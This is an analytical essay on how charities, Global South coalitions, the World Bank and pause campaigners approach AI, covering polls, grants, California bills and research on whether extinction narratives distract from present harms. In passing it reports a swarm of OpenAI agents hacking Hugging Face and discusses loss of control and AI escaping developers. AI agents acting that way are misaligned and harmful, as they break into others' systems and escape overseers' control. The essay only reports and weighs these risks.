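The Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a British charity that studies poverty, commissioned the nonprofit We and AI to find out how grassroots and non-profit organisations use generative AI and whether they take part in debates about it. For JRF's *Grassroots and non-profit perspectives on generative AI*, researchers surveyed 51 organisations in early 2024, held three discussion groups and interviewed five people. They excluded organisations whose missions were solely about digital technology, because those were probably already involved in AI debates.

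Of the organisations surveyed, 78 percent used generative AI and 73 percent had no policy on it. A befriending charity used it to suggest conversation topics for about 20 volunteers, who phone 160 people a week. Another participant said AI was doing the work of at least three people and felt uneasy about this, but saw no other way to keep the organisation going.

Thirty of the 51 organisations took no part in wider debates about AI. Of those, 19 knew of no opportunities, 16 said nobody had asked them, and 12 cited a lack of resources. Another 19 organisations said they did take part, but when asked for details, very few could describe what they had contributed or what effect it had.

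The sample is small and probably overstates AI use, because some organisations that did not use AI declined to answer. The figures are also more than two and a half years old. The reasons organisations gave for not taking part are still informative, and a government could fix the two most common ones cheaply by announcing opportunities and inviting people. However, organisations that have never taken part may underestimate how much time it takes. Money is a bigger obstacle to regular involvement than to attending a single meeting.

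These organisations know things that a model tester does not. A debt adviser can explain which official letters people are too frightened to open, how long a family can manage without a payment, and whether a telephone appeal helps someone with no phone credit. In the fraud example, these details largely determine how much harm the 49,500 mistaken flags cause.

In *An update on AI at JRF*, Ibison warns that charities should not treat adopting AI as an end in itself, and should also examine the natural resources, labour and extreme wealth behind the tools they use. Ibison finds that organisations without a technology mission have been largely missing from that discussion. JRF's own dedicated AI programme ended in 2025, and it has no separate policy area for technology, though it planned to carry what it had learned into its other work on poverty. It has also funded a chatbot that explains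 people's legal rights to social care, so it does not regard AI only as a threat.

### The Global South statement

Organisations in poorer countries object to the structure of the whole AI industry. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) in July, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum is a coalition of 45 organisations and the alliance is a network of 26 (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, 2026). They argue that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while poorer countries supply minerals, land, energy and badly treated labour but have no say in the result. CIPESA (2026), an African member of the alliance, also published the full text, which contains five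 demands.

1. End "AI extractivism". AI developers should follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. They should also respect a global minimum standard for decent work and the environment.
2. Share responsibility unequally. Climate treaties recognise that all countries are responsible for the climate but that some should do more than others. The coalitions want the same principle for AI, with global commitments to support infrastructure and models that poorer countries run themselves.
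3. Hold companies to account. Governments should adopt a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations. They should also halt the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, including spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or bodies.
4. Write fairer rules for data. Countries should be able to regulate data that crosses their borders to suit their own development, and communities should have rights over the reuse of their data.
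5. Build public computing power. A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would give researchers in poorer countries access to shared facilities.

The proposed moratorium covers particular uses of AI and would not stop companies from developing more capable models. Of these uses, social scoring is the closest to the welfare cases, but Amnesty and the Danish authorities disagree about whether a fraud detector counts as social scoring. The coalitions also object to discrimination in automated decisions about public services, but they do not say what a claimant should be able to do about such a decision.

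The climate principle is harder to apply to AI. Countries' past emissions can be estimated in tonnes, which gives negotiators a starting point for dividing the costs, but responsibility for harm from AI has no such measure. Data centre capacity is one possible basis, but it would make China one of the largest contributors. China has negotiated as a developing country in climate talks and may expect the same treatment on AI.

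The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also calls for labour protections, financing and help for countries to build their own expertise. Governments of poorer countries want some of the same things. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and says that a handful of large economies cannot decide the rules alone.

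But giving poorer countries more influence over AI rules would not necessarily help poor people. In India, Telangana's state government cancelled families' valid ration cards. More Indian influence over international AI rules would help those families only if India used it on their behalf, and a government that runs such systems might prefer weaker rules. The demands for protection and for national influence can therefore conflict, and the organisations need to press their own governments as well as foreign companies.

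### The World Bank's case for small AI

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is much more optimistic. It argues that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because it can supply expertise that poorer countries lack. Its examples include faster medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers and help for teachers planning lessons. Countries do not need to build the largest models to get these benefits. The Bank recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that can work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones where electricity and internet access are limited.

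The Bank says countries should first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages and needs, and over time work towards building frontier AI and its infrastructure. It expects the biggest benefits to come from adapting. A crop-advice tool without information on the local planting season would be of little use to a farmer, however advanced its model.

The Bank is optimistic partly because AI is spreading quickly. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use, according to the Bank's own figures.

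AI could make workers everywhere more productive and still widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The National (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that AI could raise the productivity of jobs by 16.2 percent in developing countries and 18.7 percent in advanced economies. If a worker in a poor country produces $5,000 worth of goods a year and one in a rich country produces $50,000, those gains would raise their output to $5,810 and $59,350. The poorer worker would be better off, but the difference in output would grow from $45,000 to $53,540. People concerned mainly with poverty could welcome this result even if those concerned mainly with inequality might not.

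The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) warns that without deliberate action AI could widen gaps between and within countries and create risks to safety and rights. The Bank also agrees with the Global South coalitions that relying on a few foreign suppliers is risky. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models after an American export control order. Any clinic or school that depended on them, in any country, would have lost access. Tools that run on local devices would avoid this problem.

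The two sides disagree more about ownership. The Bank sees an advantage in industry concentration, because a country can customise a model that others spent billions of dollars building. The coalitions want public computing facilities because even open-source models often run on infrastructure that a few companies control. Customising is quicker and cheaper. Public facilities would be a form of insurance against that control, and poor countries would have to decide whether they or their donors should pay for it before electricity or teachers.

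### Whether strict rules would delay the benefits

Supporters of rapid adoption worry that strict rules would keep useful tools from people who have no alternative. A two-year wait for screening software may do little harm at a hospital with ten eye specialists, but in a district with none, patients could go blind in the meantime. If, hypothetically, the software would save the sight of 400 people a year, 800 people would lose their sight because of the delay.

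That calculation assumes that the software works as well in the district as it did where its developers tested it. If it misses half the cases among local patients, and nurses stop referring anyone it passes as healthy, it could leave some people worse off. A three-month local trial might reveal the problem, but if the software turns out to be good, 100 people would lose their sight because of the delay. The Bank's own advice to adapt tools to local conditions implies some delay too. The precautionary principle could justify a trial or a ban, and the coalitions do not say how much evidence of safety would be enough.

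Rules for AI in public services can depend on what an agency does with a prediction. A claimant cannot ignore a suspended payment the way a farmer can ignore weather forecasts after receiving a bad one. Sorting AI by technique would not solve the problem, because fraud detectors are predictive algorithms, which the Bank says are also largely responsible for the gains already visible in public services. A ban on prediction in those services would stop weather forecasts as well as fraud scores.

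Protecting claimants need not cause much delay. An agency could use its fraud detector but keep paying everyone it flags until an official has heard their side. In the invented example, with payments of £100 a week and six-week investigations, the agency would pay the 9,000 cheats another £5.4 million, some of which it might recover later. The 49,500 honest claimants would still receive the nearly £30 million they were owed.

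## The case for public campaigns to slow or halt advanced AI

PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want governments to slow or halt the development of more capable AI, whereas climate and anti-poverty organisations mostly want to change where companies build data centres or how governments use AI. The three groups argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that competing companies will not stop on their own, and that governments will stop them only if voters insist. On this view, consulting the public is not enough because a government can ignore the results, so somebody has to organise voters so that a government would lose votes by ignoring them.

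Campaigners have already decided against taking the risk and want other people to join them, whereas a citizens' assembly might hear the evidence and conclude that the risk is worth taking.

### The danger, the race and the voters

Part of the evidence for the danger comes from recent accidents. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That is far less serious than human extinction, so the argument for slowing or halting AI depends on a forecast that AI will become more powerful faster than researchers learn to control it.

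Campaigners can make their case even if a disaster is unlikely. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone within ten years would give each person a risk of death of about one in 1,000 a year. That is ten times Britain's rough limit for the risk an industrial plant poses to a member of the public. But nobody can measure the probability of such a disaster, and someone who puts it at one in a million can reasonably reject the campaign.

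Campaigners also have to explain why a company that took the danger seriously would keep developing advanced AI. In an invented example, two companies can each race to build a more powerful model or pause. If both race, each earns $100 billion. If only one races, it earns $200 billion and the other earns nothing. If both pause, each earns $50 billion from its existing products. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both race, 6 percent if one does and zero if neither does, and a catastrophe would cost each company $1 trillion. Each company's earnings minus the expected cost of a catastrophe are as follows, in billions of dollars.

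| | The rival races | The rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 0 | 140 |
| The company pauses | −60 | 50 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with nothing. If both had paused, each would have had $50 billion. A fine of more than $90 billion for racing would make pausing the better choice in either case, but a government can impose it only on companies within its reach. If the rival is in another country and keeps racing, the company that paused loses $60 billion.

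In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Some signs suggest that companies would accept a joint pause. Claims Journal reports that, after the 2026 breaches, Anthropic's chief executive promised to slow development of the most advanced models. Austin notes that the companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. Both companies in the invented example would also gain from an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

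The evidence that governments act when voters insist is mixed. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Polls found that more than 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of one. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, and historians still disagree about how much the movement contributed. Local officials have responded much faster to opposition to data centres, but they were protecting their own districts' wells and electricity bills.

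### The campaign groups

PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Most of its members are volunteers, and its protests are usually small. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, and examines why so few people protest despite worry about AI. Only a few dozen people joined PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, but two months later 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google of breaking a promise on safety.

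ControlAI, based in London, puts more of its effort into meeting legislators in person. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, is by far the richest of the three. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million. The institute lobbies, advertises, grades AI companies on safety and makes grants to other organisations. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, the institute's director of policy, Brakel (2026), responded to a call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise.

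A newer campaign, Team Human, tries to reach people who would never go to a protest. *Keep Humans in Control of AI* says that the campaign's leaders are online creators with more than 300 million subscribers, among them the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober. Its pledge calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The subscriber figure indicates the campaign's potential reach, not its support. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, and most subscribed to watch videos about science or business.

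These groups have different aims. A slowdown would let companies keep building more capable models, but more slowly, while a pause would stop them until they met some condition. In its petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), WeMove Europe asks the European Union to work for a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. It also wants companies to be legally responsible for harm. Under such a pause, companies would have to prove safety, whereas now regulators usually have to prove danger.

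### How pressure reaches a government

Briefing legislators often takes fewer resources than any other campaign method. A legislator with a small staff may never have heard anyone explain how an AI model could escape its developer's control. A campaigner can explain this in half an hour and then ask for something small and public, such as a signature on a statement. Each signature makes signing less risky for other cautious politicians, and campaigners can more easily ask those who have signed for a parliamentary question, a debate or a bill.

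*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that there were bills in both the United States and Britain by September. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed another (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Few bills introduced in Congress become law, but a bill gives campaigners something specific to ask of every other member and a record of who refused.

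A petition's effect depends on its legal form. The British government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those that reach 100,000. The European Commission must answer a European citizens' initiative that gathers a million signatures, but it need not propose a law. An ordinary online petition obliges nobody to act, but it gives the organisers a list of people to contact again. Team Human asks Americans for a postal code so that it can send each signature to the signer's own representative, who has more reason than other legislators to care about it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

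Election spending is the most direct way to threaten a politician. American charities may not support or oppose candidates, so a campaign has to do this through a separate organisation, whose donors get no tax deduction. Super PACs, a type of political committee, may spend unlimited sums on advertising if they do not coordinate with a candidate. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is on the other side. Candidates who favour regulation can therefore owe some of their support to Anthropic, a company that PauseAI wants to stop.

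### The statement on superintelligence

The best-known demand for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which its introduction defines as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. In its launch announcement, the institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

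Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and Meghan, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories of the call for a ban. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported more than 800 public figures at the launch, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. By July 2026 the total was at least 71,390.

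That total does not measure public opinion, since the signatories chose themselves and anyone in the world could sign. The statement is better evidence that people who agree on little else will publicly support a ban. Some of that agreement may depend on how short the statement is. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how large a minority of doubters could keep the ban in force. "Public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or the verdict of a citizens' assembly, and the public could be America's or the world's.

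Enforcement is harder still, because an inspector can't confirm that a system outperforms all humans until somebody has built it, which is what the ban is meant to prevent. A workable law would have to forbid something that inspectors can measure earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or models that pass certain tests.

### What the polls asked

Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers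 regulation in general. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) offers an earlier comparison. Austin cites figures of 57 and 63 percent from a Wall Street Journal poll but does not give the questions or describe the sample.

| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026; 1,202 adults | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
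| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same survey | What American AI companies should do about the pace of development (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Navigator Research | Published October 21, 2026 | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
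| Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin | Cited in October 2026 | Immediate federal regulation | 57% in favour |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin | Cited in October 2026 | A pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place | 63% in favour |
| Verasight | July 30 to August 4, 2025; 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |

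The polls' margins of error are about three percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain majorities this large. Different pollsters asking different questions also got similar answers. It is safe to conclude that most Americans want more caution than their government has required.

Support for a halt is much weaker. Only 30 percent in Quinnipiac's survey chose to stop development, and that option would let it resume once someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Citing the 77 percent who want to slow or stop AI as support for a ban would therefore overstate that support.

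Small changes to a question can also change who agrees. Quinnipiac's question about standards mentions slower development as the only downside. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on slowing down if it meant potentially falling behind other countries. In Quinnipiac's survey, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China.

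Support for a pause also depends on the alternative offered. In a CNBC poll, 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement preferred to let companies continue while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Verasight gave no such alternative and told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have encouraged agreement. The Wall Street Journal result, as Austin describes it, covers AI development and data centres together, so someone worried only about electricity bills could have said yes.

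Respondents also have different fears from many campaigners. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. A law against hacking tools might satisfy most of the first group but do little about loss of control.

The greatest weakness of this public support is that few people vote on it. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) found that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7 percent the previous December, compared with 60 percent for inflation and the cost of living. Even voters who care about AI may not know whom to vote for, since 39 percent of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle it well.

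A minority can still decide a close election. If 16 percent of a district's voters care strongly about AI and one in eight of them switches to the more cautious candidate, that 2 percent of all voters changes the gap between the two candidates by four points.

### Working inside the companies or pressing from outside

Some campaigners think safety researchers who work in or with AI companies have been co-opted. The researchers' salaries, shares and access to models depend on firms that want to keep building, and a company can use their work to reassure legislators. Some of their research has also made AI more profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train a model to give better answers, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Anthropic's share sale in November added to the suspicion. Its newly rich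 employees may give a lot of money to AI safety, and campaigners expect most of it to fund technical research and very little to fund lobbying.

Researchers can reply that the companies will build the next model with or without them, and that somebody has to find its faults. Outsiders seldom have the access to do this. Campaigners also rely on insiders' findings. WeMove Europe argues in its appeal that politicians should listen because people who know the technology "inside out" are asking for a break. That argument would be much weaker if everyone who worried about AI refused to work on it.

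An employee may find a serious fault and be unable to publish it, so inside knowledge does not guarantee independence. Some researchers leave for this reason or others. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, joined Sanders and Bannon at a campaign event in September. Researchers who leave can speak more freely but no longer see the newest models, so the campaign needs either a steady supply of people who have recently left or rules that protect employees who speak out.

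Researchers also complain that pressure without technical detail produces bad rules. The 2023 letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within two years, models small enough to run on a good laptop could match GPT-4 on many tests, so a permanent law with the same limit would have covered ordinary software without singling out the dangerous systems. A badly designed pause could also make later progress more sudden than if nobody had paused. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips, and their computing power doubled every year, they would end a two-year pause with four times as much of it ready to use.

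Campaigners can answer that legislators rarely write technical limits well on any subject, and usually leave them to a regulator who can revise them. The department that Sanders and Casar propose could set and revise those limits. A pause could also cover new chips and data centres. Researchers who want better rules can help to write them, although a good draft is useless until enough legislators want a law. I think a fairer test of the complaint is whether campaigners accept the corrections.

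The other fear is that if slowing AI becomes the cause of one American party, the other may oppose it whatever the evidence, as happened with climate change. In the AP-NORC survey, 76 percent of Democrats already thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Trump wants development to go faster, and Republican politicians have reason not to oppose him.

Campaigners have tried to prevent this by recruiting from both sides. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include PauseAI, ControlAI, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents their shared principles as the goals of a new movement. In *Hit the brakes*, Stan (2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington,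 and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Such a coalition will find it harder to agree on a law. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a new federal department, and many conservatives who distrust AI companies also distrust federal departments.

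## Do present harms and catastrophic risks compete for attention?

Campaigners who warn that AI could end humanity want some of the same things from governments as charities that help people falsely accused because of benefits software. Both want independent checks on AI companies, for example. Yet many civil society organisations think that talk of catastrophe draws attention, money and legislation away from harm that AI is already doing. This has been their main quarrel with technical AI safety researchers.

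The disagreement became public in 2023, when more than 100 organisations protested about the guest list and agenda of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee warned soon afterwards that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the underlying complaint as deferred justice. If society deals with speculative dangers first, people whom AI already harms have to wait. Critics add that the delay suits AI companies, because future dangers do not require them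 to change the products they sell now.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction claim into causal steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and so attracts investment that draws effort away from present harms. For that to be right, investment must have risen, the talk must have caused the rise, and the rise must have reduced work on present harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fears.

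People who worry about catastrophic risk can make the opposite complaint. Victims of present harms can sue, talk to journalists and join an organisation, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to do any of this, so a government that responds mainly to complaints will prepare for it too late. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In California, present concerns counted against a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because it took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

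The two kinds of harm may also worsen each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the damage AI already does to politics and society could make existential risks worse. For example, if widespread faked videos led many people to stop believing their government, it would be harder for that government to organise the response to a pandemic.

The claim that catastrophic risks distract from present harms would be supported if people became less concerned about present harms after reading about extinction, if a funder cut grants for work on discrimination to pay for work on loss of control, or if a bill on welfare algorithms failed because legislators had spent their time on frontier models. The same kinds of evidence in the other direction would support the claim that present harms distract from catastrophic risks. Showing that one subject gets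 more attention than the other would not be enough, since it might have received more attention even if the two did not compete.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how existential risk narratives affect readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

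Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

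The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
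|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

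Reading about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause it. This reading did not reliably reduce their worry about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they worried slightly more. In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the distraction claim, and Study 3 did not replicate it. The Study 3 estimate is compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so it rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2 among those participants, but not a small one. The two studies also differed in ways that could affect the results. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind, whereas people in Study 3 rated all of them.

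The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from following the news for years. They could also rate two dangers as equally serious, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by a commentator on the safety side, went further and treated the distraction claim as false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, accepting that the result counts against distraction in individual readers but leaving open what happens to funding, official agendas and regulators' attention.

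Campaigners against catastrophic risk may need to talk about present harms to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is closer to daily life, such as lost jobs, strained relationships or mental health.

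### Grants and laws

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset compiled by one author, lists about $764 million in grants for AI safety since 2005. About $335 million of that was granted between 2024 and mid-2026, or roughly $134 million a year. Governments overtook philanthropists as the main source around 2023, and the British government's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million of the total.

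Funding for present concerns is similar in size. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten American foundations would spend $100 million a year for five years on AI's effects on work, democracy, education, the arts and security. The comparison is rough because this is a pledge, while the dataset lists grants, and some of the "security" money could go to research that the dataset would count as safety. Still, these figures do not suggest that catastrophic risk has taken nearly all the money.

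The totals cannot show whether money moved from one cause to the other. Researchers would need to follow individual funders over time to find out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for work on threats to humanity's future, is a partial example. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts its AI grants for that year at about $34 million, or 86 percent of the total. The author has the impression that the fund used to spend a larger share on nuclear war and other global dangers. AI seems to have displaced other catastrophic risks there, rather than work on discrimination or welfare. Different donors pay for much of the work on each kind of harm, which makes direct competition less likely. Competition is more plausible within government departments, which have to pay for both from one budget.

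The clearest case of lost attention is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit to summarise the science for policymakers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered, and said that their work would complement broader assessments such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The new edition still covers scams, unreliable systems and jobs. The change matters mainly for ministers who don't also read a broader assessment, since they will learn nothing from the safety report about environmental impacts such as data centres' water use.

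There is little evidence on legislation, but California is a useful test because one governor decided on bills about present harms and bills about catastrophic risks within weeks of each other.

| Year | Bill | Main concern | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047: safety duties for developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risk | Vetoed |
| 2024 | SB 926: a crime of distributing sexual deepfakes | Present harm | Signed |
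| 2025 | SB 53: published safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Signed |
| 2025 | SB 243: protections for users of companion chatbots | Present harm | Signed |
| 2025 | SB 7: human oversight of automated decisions at work | Present harm | Vetoed |

In 2025 a law on catastrophic risk did not prevent a law on chatbots. Business groups had opposed the two vetoed bills, which would have imposed broad duties on businesses, so the cost to industry may explain Newsom's decisions better than the type of harm does. However, five selected bills are not enough evidence to settle the question.

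Events in Europe can be explained without anyone's fear of extinction, although at first they seem to give the distraction claim more support. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which include decisions about welfare benefits, by up to 16 months. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready, and companies had been lobbying for lighter rules.

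### Two research communities

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that only some discussed existential risk directly. Civil society organisations sometimes assume that the field is mostly about extinction, but the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can make a system fail. Others dealt with monitoring, deliberate attacks and systems that explore dangerous actions while learning.

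The review probably understates interest in catastrophe. Its search ended in November 2023 and mostly excluded preprints and online forums, where much of that discussion takes place. It also used search terms such as "robust", which bring in many ordinary engineering papers. Even so, it found a large body of safety research that people with no opinion about superintelligence could support. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that treating safety as a matter of preventing extinction excludes such people from the field, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

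Researchers on present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and they seldom write papers with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, divided almost equally between the two fields, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same community. The evidence is weaker for their warning that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, but the figure was still 53 percent when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

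A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), used a language model to classify how 3,555 papers treated the other field. About 95 percent did not engage with it in any depth. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32, fewer than 1 percent of the full sample, attacked the other field's approach. The researchers checked 272 of the classifications, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the final agreement is not an independent check. But 95 percent is too large a majority for classification errors to overturn the main result, that the fields mostly ignore each other, at least in print.

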